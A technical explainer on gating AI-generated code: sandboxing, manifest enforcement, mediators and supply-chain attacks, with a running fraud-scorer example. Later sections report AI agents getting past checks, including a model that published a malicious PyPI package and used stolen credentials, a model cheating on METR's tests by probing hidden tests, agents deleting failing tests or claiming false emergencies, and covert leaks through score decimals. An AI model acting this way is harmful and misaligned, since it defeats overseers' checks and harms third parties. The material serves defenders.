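*Native Client*, Google's 2009 system for running untrusted x86 code in a browser, divides the code into 32-byte blocks that no instruction may straddle. An added instruction clears the last five bits of each computed jump target, so the jump can land only at the start of a block. The validator can then find every instruction the program could execute, and it rejects any program that contains a forbidden one, including any direct system call. The program must instead get services through a trusted runtime, which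 provides no way to open a network connection or a local file.

The validator needed fewer than 600 C statements, which is close to the small size Anderson wanted for a checking mechanism. Early tests with randomly altered programs still exposed critical defects in it. The developers also put a second sandbox around the first to filter system calls.

Google has since deprecated Native Client, but its assembler became the basis for *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (LFI) in the LLVM compiler. LFI gives each sandbox a region of 4 GiB. On ARM processors, one form of memory access adds the lower 32 bits of an address to the start of the region. Because a 32-bit offset is always less than 4 GiB, the resulting address always falls inside the region. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia (2024) reported a 7% slowdown with reads, writes and jumps all confined.

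Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues give separate figures for two processors in a later proposal, *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. The 2025 LLVM slides by LFI's developers put the slowdown from WebAssembly at 37.5% when wasm2c translates it into C.

| System | Benchmark and processor | Only writes and jumps confined | Reads confined too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues, 1993 | SPEC92 and other C programs, DECstation | 4.3% | 21.8% |
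| Wahbe and colleagues, 1993 | SPEC92 and other C programs, DEC Alpha | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| *Native Client*, 2009 | SPEC2000, 32-bit x86 | Not given | About 5% on average, 12% at worst |
| LFI, from Yedidia and colleagues | SPEC 2017, Apple M2 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| LFI, from Yedidia and colleagues | SPEC 2017, AMD Ryzen 9 | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| WebAssembly through wasm2c, 2025 | SPEC 2017, ARM64 | Not applicable | 37.5% |

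Each system's developers measured its overhead, and LFI's developers also supplied the WebAssembly figure. The figures for Native Client leave out its second sandbox. All the benchmarks consist mainly of heavy computation, so they measure the slowdown from confining memory accesses but not from frequent calls to other services.

LLVM's documentation describes an assembler directive that turns off LFI's protective rewriting for code that is already safe. A hostile generator could put that directive in its own code. The gate must therefore run LFI's separate verifier on the finished binary, even if an approved compiler built it. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) reports a formal proof that programs the verifier accepts never read or write outside their region. The proof was feasible partly because the verifier is little more than a list of permitted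 instructions. The proof covers only ARM64, and LLVM's documentation still lists the x86-64 rewrites for memory accesses and jumps as not implemented.

### Filters, gVisor and Firecracker

Most companies confine a whole process instead of a region within one. The lightest method is a *system-call filter*, such as Linux's seccomp. A process installs a set of rules that it can't later remove, and the kernel applies them to every system call. The filter can read the call's number and raw arguments but can't follow a pointer to a file name, so it can refuse all attempts to open files but can't choose which files to allow by name.

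Linux can also pause a system call while a supervising program inspects it. Hu and colleagues warn against letting the call continue after inspection, because another thread can change its arguments before the kernel runs it. All of these filters still pass permitted calls to the kernel shared by every program on the machine, so a flaw in how the kernel handles one of those calls could let an attacker escape confinement.

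gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts another kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, handles most Linux system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw that the smaller set of calls can reach.

Firecracker, an open-source tool from Amazon, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. A candidate that takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the processor's support for virtual machines, in the host kernel's use of that support, or in Firecracker itself, which emulates only a few simple devices.

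The team can't use the percentages in the table to predict how much these tools will slow the fraud scorer, because the tools mostly slow system calls, networking and disk access rather than arithmetic. The scorer spends much of its time waiting for the network, so the team should measure complete requests in each sandbox. For functional tests, where a few extra milliseconds don't matter, a fresh virtual machine for each candidate is a sensible default. The validation service can destroy the machine afterwards, along with anything the candidate left behind.

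### Enforcing the fraud scorer's manifest

The capability manifest has no effect until something enforces it. He and Yu suggest sandboxes, policy engines and operating system controls, but do not say which should enforce each clause. The table below shows one possible assignment. It relies on a *proxy*, a trusted program outside the sandbox that passes requests to the scorer and passes the scorer's calls to the feature store.

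| Clause | Enforcement | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Network: feature store only | A firewall outside the sandbox lets the scorer reach only the proxy | The connection fails |
| Files: none | A system-call filter refuses to open files | The call fails |
| Libraries: two | The gate inspects the image, and the file rule prevents later loading | The gate refuses the image |
| Memory: 256 MB | The operating system sets a limit | The operating system stops the process |
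| Latency: 75 ms at the 95th percentile | The proxy times every request | The proxy reports it, and can cut off very slow requests |
| Feature-store calls: one per request | The proxy counts them | The proxy refuses the second call |
| Credentials: the feature store's token | The proxy adds the token itself, so the scorer never receives it | The scorer has no credential to leak |
| Background work: none | The host pauses the sandbox whenever no request is open | The work stops |

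The file clause can't apply literally because the example scorer is a Python program, and Python has to read its own library files when it starts. The filter should therefore take effect only after start-up. For the network clause, the manifest gives the feature store by name, and the proxy should look up that name. If the scorer could do lookups itself, it could leak customers' data by hiding it in the names it asked for.

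Counting feature-store calls per request is difficult because a busy scorer handles many requests at once. If two calls arrive while two requests are open, each request may have caused one, or one request may have caused both. The proxy can't rely on the scorer to label its calls correctly, but it could attach a single-use ticket to each request and require a ticket for every call. A malicious scorer might use one request's ticket for another, but it could never make more calls than it received requests.

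### Two calls where the protocol allows one

In He and Yu's example, after the scorer has passed the gate, a change in production traffic causes it to make two feature-store calls for some requests. A *Runtime Verification Layer*, their term for monitoring and enforcement outside the generated code, records the violation in the signed ledger described earlier. The entry covers one minute and gives the artifact's digest, the broken clause, the observed value (2) and the allowed value (1). It also stores a digest of the detailed trace and a pointer to a restricted copy, so that the ledger doesn't expose customers' data.

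The monitor then quarantines the route, which stops the affected kind of request from reaching the scorer. He and Yu don't describe what happens to those transactions. The team could send them to an earlier admitted version or to human reviewers, or return the "dependency unavailable" error that the protocol allows. Approving them automatically would let an attacker escape scoring by triggering the fault.

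In this example, the monitor detects the second call after it has happened. The ticketing proxy would have refused it, but the scorer might then have failed on those requests. Recording the violation first is probably better for an extra database read, but the sandbox should block a connection to an unknown address before reporting it.

The ledger entry also starts a repair. Another program turns it into a *repair context*, a record of which clause failed and under what conditions. The generator uses this record to write a patch, which is a new candidate and must pass every check before it replaces the old version.

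A repair could pass those checks without fixing anything, because the original scorer passed them too. Before the repaired scorer arrives, the team should add the traffic that caused the violation to its withheld tests and confirm that the old scorer now fails. It should also keep raw transaction fields out of the repair context, because the protocol allows a transaction ID to be any string and an attacker could use one to give the generator an instruction.

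Monitoring covers only the part of the protocol that an outside observer can check, such as a latency limit or a count of calls. The hidden branch that favours one account would produce a well-formed response with a low score, just as an honest transaction would, and the monitor would record a minute of full compliance.

### How a mediator checks a disk write

The controls described so far restrict code to permitted actions, but a permitted action can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues designed the fixed mediator described earlier for cases where nobody can undo the damage. The generated code can only propose actions, and the mediator carries one out only if the specification would produce that action for the current request.

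In their disk-driver example, the kernel asks for a write of eight blocks, numbers 100 to 107, from a memory buffer called B. The specification takes the operation, starting block, length and buffer from the kernel's request. The driver may choose only which free slot in the device's command queue to use. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The mediator keeps the kernel's request and passes it to the driver.
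2. The driver asks which slots are free and which memory it may use. The mediator answers and issues a single-use token tied to this request and to the state the driver has just seen.
3. The driver proposes to write eight blocks from B, starting at block 200.
4. The mediator checks the token and compares the proposal with the original request. Because 200 isn't 100, it rejects the proposal and cancels the token, and the disk never receives a command.

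An IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, wouldn't catch this. Buffer B would pass its check, and the IOMMU never receives block numbers.

If the driver had proposed block 100, the mediator would have issued the command and read the result itself. The specification lists three possible results: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, and a partial write. It also determines what the mediator records for each, so the driver can't misreport what happened. The mediator holds a lock from the check to the end of the action so that another driver's action can't change the situation in between.

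If everything the design relies on works, every sequence of completed actions complies with the specification. The driver can still propose nothing, choose the slowest permitted slot, or leak information through its timing. The mediator will also enforce any mistake in the specification.

The position paper reports no implementation, so nobody yet knows how much the lock would slow a fast disk or how large the mediator would become. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the mediator would be smaller than the verification tools it replaces, and they call it "a fair doubt" whether drivers can meet the cost test.

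### When mediation is possible

Hu and colleagues set six conditions for this kind of mediation. Whether the first three hold depends on the actions the mediator receives, but engineers can make the last three hold.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each action shows which operation it belongs to | A write to a directory's disk block could be creating, deleting or renaming something |
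| Spec-input observability | The mediator sees every input the specification uses | Creating a directory depends on the user's permissions, but disk writes don't carry them |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group actions by operation and recover their order | Several operations write to the same blocks at once, without labels |
| Completeness | Every outside change goes through the mediator | The driver alters shared memory before it proposes anything |
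| Outcome enumerability | The specification lists every result an action can have | The device returns an unlisted result, and the mediator has to guess what to record |
| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate, visible action | Survival depends on the order of earlier writes, which the mediator would have to reconstruct |

The failures in the first three rows come from placing the mediator too low. A mediator can check a disk driver at the level of device commands, because the effect of a command such as "write eight blocks at 100" is clear from the command itself. But it can't tell which file operation a file system's raw disk writes serve without rebuilding much of the file system, including the kind of code it was supposed to guard against. Hu and colleagues conclude that the mediator should work at the interface the specification describes. For a file system,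 this means checking operations such as "create this directory", though the mediator would then have to keep its own record of every name and the state of every file.

The fraud scorer meets most of these conditions, since its only outside actions are feature-store calls and responses. The difficulty is that its specification can't determine the correct fraud score the way a kernel's request determines the correct disk block. A team that had a formula for the correct score wouldn't need a generated scorer. A mediator could check that the decision follows from the score by fixed thresholds, but not whether a score of 0.2 was right.

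Linux developers are also trying a simpler form of confinement for drivers. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes an experimental kernel subsystem that runs drivers inside LFI sandboxes. The drivers keep the kernel's hardware privileges, but the compiler restricts their memory accesses and jumps. That should contain a stray write by the driver's own instructions. On its own, it would not detect that block 200 was the wrong block, because a valid command with the wrong block number doesn't break any memory rule. This confinement could be combined with a mediator, which needs some way to keep the driver from reaching the device directly.

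### Checking once or checking every action

A check at admission adds no overhead while the code runs, and it can refuse a bad program before any customer depends on it. However, each regenerated version needs a new check, and a bad program admitted by mistake can keep misbehaving until someone notices. A run-time check adds overhead to every action, and its refusals can interrupt a live service, but it carries over unchanged to the next version and runs on the inputs that attackers actually use.

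Some systems check code both before it starts and while it runs. Hu and colleagues class Native Client as a run-time check, but it also has a validator that runs once, before the program starts, to confirm that every computed jump has its protective instruction. Those instructions then act on each jump as the program runs. The one-time check can be small because the hard part, determining where each jump will go, is left until run time.

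Searching for the fraud scorer's hidden branch by testing ten million accounts before admission takes nearly three hours for each version and misses accounts that open later. A run-time control can cover those accounts too. In production, the proxy could replace the account number and transaction ID in every request with random stand-ins. It would restore the account number when the scorer called the feature store, and the transaction ID in the response. The hidden branch could then never identify the favoured account by its number. Scores from a scorer without such a branch should not change, because two accounts with identical data should get the same score anyway. A branch that responded to an unusual combination of account data would still work, so the team would still need the withheld tests and a proof where one is feasible.

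The main irreversible harm the scorer could do is leak customer data. The firewall and proxy block the obvious routes, but data could still leak through the scorer's response, because the protocol accepts any number from 0 to 1 as a risk score. A hostile scorer could encode part of a customer's record in the later decimal places, where an attacker who can see the scores could read it. If the proxy rounded every score to two decimal places, there would be only 101 possible values, so the score could carry fewer than seven bits per request.

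## Screening dependencies and protecting the build tools

The fraud scorer's protocol allows two named libraries. If an attacker publishes a poisoned release of one of them, a scorer that uses it still follows that rule, and reviewers can read every line the coding agent wrote without seeing the harmful code. The library runs in the same process as the scorer, so it can change any score. The sandbox still confines the library, though, and the tests might expose the harmful code.

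A harmful tool in the pipeline is worse than a harmful dependency. A scanner or compiler runs before the admission decision, often on a machine that holds passwords, and it may leave nothing in the image to inspect. If the tool is one of the validators, it can also report a pass for any code the attacker wants admitted.

### Three attacks through trusted releases

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. In 2020, attackers had malware on the server that built it. According to CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, the malware waited for the compiler to start work on Orion, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update, and later estimated that the attackers had used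 it to break into fewer than 100 of them. Customers trusted SolarWinds' signature, which was valid, but no check confirmed that the compiler had used the source code its developers wrote. The company has since begun building its software in separate environments and comparing the results.

An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that, on some systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote login. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, has confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed both release archives, so they would have passed a signature check.

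The harmful code sat in XZ's public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that activated it existed only in the release archives. Nothing guaranteed that the archives matched the repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, though such archives routinely contain extra generated files, which made the script less conspicuous. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should.

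In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages. An infected package ran a script as soon as someone installed it. The script searched the machine for credentials using TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding leaked secrets. If it found an npm publishing token, it released infected versions of the victim's packages. GitHub, which owns npm, reported removing more than 500 compromised packages.

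The registry accepted packages from anyone with a valid publishing token, without evidence that the maintainer wanted to publish them. GitHub responded with plans to require two-factor login for publishing by hand and to limit token lifetimes to seven days. The seven-day limit helps less than it seems to, because a worm can use a token within seconds, and the TanStack attackers needed only a token that a running workflow had just received.

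### A scanner that stole credentials

Trivy is an open-source scanner that looks for known weaknesses in software, including container images. Many teams run it on GitHub through an *action*, a packaged step that a workflow usually fetches by version tag. As with image tags, anyone with enough access to the action's repository can move that tag to different code.

According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. Mondoo says the team didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used a valid old token to steal the new ones. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action, and all seven tags of a companion action, to malicious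 commits.

The attacker also published a harmful version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* found it on GitHub, on the package manager Homebrew and in Amazon's image store. The tags pointed to malicious code for about 12 hours, going by the times in *When the Security Scanner Becomes the Weapon* (2026).

A workflow that had used the same old version for a year could now fetch new code under the same name. A check that the action came from Aqua's official repository would have passed. Checking author names would not have helped either, because Git lets anyone write any name in a commit, and ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) describes commits that impersonated known contributors. Moving the tag would have had no effect on a workflow that identified the action by its full commit hash.

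The malicious actions stole credentials from the pipelines that ran them. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, cites research by the security firm Wiz on the group that attacked Trivy and LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. In each case, the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. The worst loss for the fraud team would be the key used to sign verdicts.

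The team should therefore run a scanner as it would run a candidate, with a read-only copy of the code, no credentials and no network access. It should supply the scanner's list of known weaknesses as a file. This protects the keys, but a corrupted scanner can still report that it found nothing. The team could include an image with known flaws in every batch and discard the batch if the scanner misses them. That would catch a scanner that passes everything, but not one that hides only the attacker's code.

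### A poisoned extension for a coding agent

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for Cursor's code editor served a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. Cursor said in its *Security notice* that at most 5,000 users were affected. It first named only version 2.1.313 in the notice. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Cursor later added 2.1.312.

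The attack began when Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key gave read-only access to stored records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal services, and another stolen credential let the attacker put files directly into the marketplace's cache.

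Developers trusted the marketplace and the extension's official identifier, which the malicious copy also had. Cursor says the attacker compromised neither Anthropic's own extension nor Open VSX, the public registry that Cursor's marketplace uses. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) had reported early on that the malicious package was on Open VSX. Cursor's account is probably more reliable because it followed weeks of investigation, although Cursor is describing its own failure.

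The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced that Open VSX would scan extensions at publication. That scan can't catch a file that an attacker later puts in someone else's cache. The missing protection was a check on the developer's machine that the file matched a digest signed by Anthropic.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It added the attacker's SSH key to the machine, tried to open a tunnel for remote login, and sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. Cursor says the login would have failed on most machines because turning on SSH needs administrator rights. Phorion, the security firm that analysed the code, warned that the backdoor would work on a Mac where the owner had already enabled remote login.

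A poisoned coding agent adds little risk if the gate was designed to handle code from a hostile one. The greater danger is that the agent runs on the same machine a person uses to approve code. An attacker who controls that machine can approve the agent's changes in the person's name. If a change needs two approvals and both reviewers have installed the same compromised extension, the attacker can supply both, and the record will show that two people agreed. Reviewers of sensitive code should therefore approve it from a machine without coding agents, or confirm each approval with a physical security key.

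### Package names that models invent

A coding agent can also bring in harmful code by accident. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can publish malware under those names. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Rewriting the Software Supply Chain, but is it Secure?* (2026) calls this *slopsquatting*.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models reference packages that don't exist. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the 2.23 million package references named a nonexistent package. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, many of which can search a registry as they work.

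Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared in all ten runs. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions and register the invented names it repeats. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether people would download such a package by registering an empty one under the invented name `huggingface-cli`, and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

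Checking whether a package exists protects an agent only until an attacker registers the name. This risk can arise even when no model has invented a name. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Cursor, Windsurf and other AI editors recommended extensions that weren't on Open VSX. The editors had inherited the recommendations from Microsoft, whose marketplace had those extensions, and anyone could have claimed the missing names on Open VSX.

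The fraud protocol handles this risk well by allowing only two libraries, because the gate refuses any other package name, whether or not the package exists. The risk returns when the agent asks the team to extend the list. Whoever reviews the request should find the package through the documentation of a project they already know instead of following the agent's link.

### Thompson's compiler

A very cautious operator might read the source of every library and tool and build them all from scratch. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed why even that could fail. His attack works as follows:

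1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the resulting binary and restores the original, clean source.

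From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source produces another corrupted compiler, which turns the login program's clean source into a program with a secret password. Reading either source doesn't reveal the attack, and recompiling the compiler preserves it. Reproducible builds don't help either if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler.

The attack has a practical weakness because its rules have to recognise their targets. If developers rewrite enough of the compiler, the second rule may no longer match it, and the attack ends. Neither an attacker nor an operator can be sure whether that rule will survive years of changes.

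### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this attack, *diverse double-compiling*, in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler from an independent source. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler, and write *C*(*s*) for the binary that compiler *C* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, so *A*(*s*) should equal *A*. The tester then computes

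*B*₁ = *T*(*s*) and *B*₂ = *B*₁(*s*),

and compares *B*₂ with *A*.

*B*₁ will normally differ from *A*, because *T* translates the same source into different machine instructions. But if *T* compiled *s* correctly, *B*₁ behaves as *s* specifies, and so does *A* if it hasn't been tampered with. Two compilers that implement the same source must give the same output for the same input, so *B*₁(*s*) should equal *A*(*s*), byte for byte. If *A* contains Thompson's rules, *B*₂ won't contain them and the comparison will fail.

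The test rests on several assumptions:

- *T* must compile *s* correctly and not insert the same attack. It can be slow, or have bugs that *s* doesn't trigger.
- *T* must support every language feature that *s* uses.
- Compilation must be deterministic, as for a reproducible build.
- The computer, its operating system and the comparison program must not tamper with the test.

A match shows that *A* corresponds to its source, but a backdoor written openly in *s* would appear in both binaries and pass, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler's dissertation includes a formal proof and demonstrations on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC. Another was a small Lisp compiler that a different researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted in earlier work, and the test exposed the corruption.

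The fraud team could use the same idea for some of its other tools. Two independent signature checkers should give the same result for every signature, so the gate can run both and refuse an image when the results differ. This won't work for vulnerability scanners, because two scanners routinely report different findings even when neither has been compromised.

### Pinning, mirroring and waiting

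The easiest control is to *pin* each dependency and tool by recording its exact version and digest and refusing anything else. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026) warns that pinning only the libraries a team chose for itself leaves gaps, because those libraries and their build scripts may fetch further code later. Pinning also preserves whatever the team first recorded, so a team that pinned the poisoned XZ release would have kept using it.

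An *internal mirror* is the company's own store of approved packages. If build machines can fetch packages only from there, a request for an invented package name fails at once, and changes on the public registry have no immediate effect. However, an attacker could tamper with the mirror itself, as happened with Cursor's cache, which was also a store of copies. Build machines should check the mirror's files against pinned digests that nobody with write access to the mirror can change.

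A *waiting period* keeps new releases out for a fixed time so that others can find problems first. The table gives estimates of how a seven-day wait and two other controls would have worked in the five incidents.

| Incident | Time until discovery | Seven-day wait | Digest pinned before the attack | Build without network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | More than eight months | No help | Safe until the next update | No help |
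| XZ Utils | 34 days | No help | Safe until the next update | No help |
| npm worm | A few days at most | Would have worked | Would have worked | Would have kept stolen secrets on the build machine |
| Trivy actions | About 12 hours | Would have worked, if counted from the first sight of the digest | Would have worked | Would have helped if the scanner also ran offline |
| Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Would have worked, with the same condition | Would have worked | No help, because the code ran in developers' editors |

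The waiting period has to start when the company first sees a particular digest. The attacker who compromised Trivy put new code behind old version tags, so a rule based on the age of a version would have admitted the new code without a wait.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Thoughtworks recommends a fast lane for urgent, verified patches. This is necessary, but it gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as an urgent patch. Before using the fast lane, someone should confirm the flaw in an advisory that didn't come from the account that published the patch. Even if every company waited, security firms could still discover some attacks, because they examine new packages without putting them into production. But a backdoor as well hidden as the one in XZ might go undetected for longer than companies would be willing to wait.

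To build without network access, the pipeline fetches everything on the pinned list, then cuts the connection before running any of it. An install script cannot then send out credentials or download a second payload. This control would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ attacks, because all the harmful code was already on the build machine.

### Separate rights to fetch, build, test and run

Many package managers fetch and run code in a single step, which is how the npm worm spread. ZitPit, an open-source system by Taylor and colleagues, separates the two. When a developer or agent requests outside code, ZitPit identifies the specific version. If that version is new to the company, ZitPit holds it until a policy sets what it may do. If a tag is moved to new code, ZitPit treats that code as a new version, so approval of the old code doesn't carry over.

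The policy gives one of seven verdicts rather than a yes or no. The last column contains judgments about the remaining risk, not findings by Taylor and colleagues.

| Verdict | What it allows | What harmful code might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch only | Download | Attack the program that downloads it |
| Unpack only | Unpacking and inspection, without running anything | Attack the unpacking program or the scanner |
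| Build, no network | Building in a controlled environment | Corrupt the build's output |
| Test, no secrets | Running in an isolated test environment | Behave well until it reaches production |
| Run in development | Running on a protected developer machine | Read what the developer can read |
| Run in the pipeline | Running during automated builds and tests, after stronger identity checks | Tamper with builds or steal their credentials |
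| Blocked | Nothing | Nothing, unless there is a way around ZitPit |

If the coding agent wanted a third library to format dates, the fraud team could let it build and test the library immediately, but without access to passwords. ZitPit also records each request, the exact version, the verdict and the reasons. When the team learns of an attack like Trivy's, it can look up where it allowed the affected version to run.

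Taylor and colleagues argue that people will bypass a control that slows them down, so they measured response times. They sent a small Git request to five public repositories, five times for each method. The median response time per repository ranged from 433 to 1,062 milliseconds when the request went directly to the public server, from 32 to 44 when ZitPit answered from its disk cache, and from 13 to 16 when it answered from memory.

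These figures show less than they seem to. The request only lists a repository's branches and tags, without downloading code. Any nearby cache should be faster than a distant server, with or without admission control. The measurements also cover only code that ZitPit had already approved, but developers are most likely to lose patience while waiting for a decision on a new package.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in ZitPit. Control of packages from npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, is only planned, so ZitPit couldn't yet screen the fraud scorer's Python libraries. Its controls on Rust build scripts and GitHub actions are partial. It doesn't fully cover Git repositories nested inside others or large files that Git fetches separately. It doesn't cover code that arrives by an unmanaged route, such as a browser download, at all.

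ZitPit would also become part of the trusted computing base, and Taylor and colleagues list a poisoned cache and a stolen signing key among its risks. They acknowledge that a trusted publisher can still ship bad code. ZitPit could have allowed a release like XZ's to run, since it had a valid signature and no symptom except a half-second delay at login.

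## How generated code gets past a gate, and how to test for it

A poisoned release with a valid signature will pass any gate that checks only signatures. The gate works as designed, but the design doesn't include a check on what the code does. Most failures happen because the gate lacks a property it needs, and identifying that property usually shows how to fix the gate.

| How the code gets in | What the gate lacked | Example with the fraud scorer | Remedy |
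|---|---|---|---|
| By a route that avoids the gate | Complete mediation | The service loads an unchecked plug-in after admission | Close the route, or withhold the credentials that the code would need |
| By meeting the requirements in letter only | A complete protocol | The scorer approves every payment | Add the missing clause and try it on candidates known to be bad |
| By behaving differently under test | Test conditions that match production | A branch waits for one account number | Vary the test conditions, and keep limits on the code after admission |
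| By altering the check | Tamper-proof rules and tests | The agent deletes a test that its code fails | Keep rules, tests and keys where the generator can't write |
| By changing after approval | A verdict tied to the exact code and the current rules | A script moves a tag to an untested image | Compare digests just before the code runs, and expire approvals when rules change |
| By putting pressure on a person | An independent decision | The agent claims an emergency to get an override | Accept approvals only from known people who have examined the code themselves |

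In the summer of 2026, three organisations published accounts of AI agents that got past checks or tried to. All three describe tests of the models, though in two the agents reached real systems and real people. None involved a company's gate for its own generated code, so they are evidence that these failures can happen but not of how often they do.

### Inspecting code by running it

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they had no internet access. The test machines were connected, however, because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. In one exercise, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which it took to be part of the simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real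 systems had downloaded and run it.

One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose scanner routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Installing this package ran its hidden code, which sent out the company's credentials, and the model then used them to reach more of the company's systems. This worked without anyone compromising the scanner beforehand, because the scanner ran untrusted packages where their code could reach credentials.

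*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a similar gap. The filter sits between an AI agent and the equipment of a quantum physics experiment. It runs each of the agent's scripts in a simulation and compares every operation with limits the operator has set for each device. If all the operations are within their limits, it issues a single-use authorisation for that exact script. However, a separate tool that scans the laboratory's files can run a script before the filter has reviewed it. Wang and colleagues know about this gap and have left it open for now to keep the agent efficient.

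A team looking for such routes should list every program that opens, unpacks, installs, indexes or deploys a candidate. Any that might run the code needs the same sandbox as the tests.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

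METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

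| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

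A gate that admits whatever passes its tests follows the rule in the last row, because every undetected exploit counts as a success. One defence is to keep the expected answers off the machine that runs the candidate. The test program can send inputs into the sandbox and compare the replies outside it. Intermediate submissions need the same isolation as final ones. Someone should also read a sample of the candidates that passed to see how they did it.

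Code can meet the letter of its requirements but miss their purpose without any cheating. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory, a script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. The combined power of several laser channels can also be too high even when each channel is within its own limits, unless the operator has set a limit on the total.

### Conditions that exist only in the test

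Random tests would almost never trigger the fraud scorer's hidden branch. Code can also behave differently in production by accident. He and Yu mention *race conditions*, faults that appear only when operations run in a particular order. A test environment can cause the difference too. Wang and colleagues' simulator always returns a count of zero photons for a light detector, so a script that uses the count to choose its next step follows only one of its possible paths in simulation. Similarly, if the fraud team's test feature store returned only accounts with no history, the tests would exercise only the code for new customers.

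Varying the simulated replies helps, but each extra measurement multiplies the number of paths, so a validator soon can't try them all. Wang and colleagues instead have the filter refuse scripts that visibly depend on a measurement, though it can miss a dependence written in a less obvious form. Where that risk matters, the operator also needs limits that apply while the code runs.

An agent's beliefs about its situation can also affect what it does. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, an unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the older Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Still, an agent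 that behaves well in a trial may later believe something different about how people will use its code. Its conduct in the trial is therefore weak evidence about that later code, and the gate has to test the candidate code itself.

### Altered checks and outdated approvals

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a tool that manages the instruction files and permissions of coding agents. The tool records which files it has installed and stamps the record with a secret key. By default, any program running under the same user account can read that key, so an agent working under a developer's account could change the record and stamp it again. Madatha says the default stamp detects accidental damage, not forgery.

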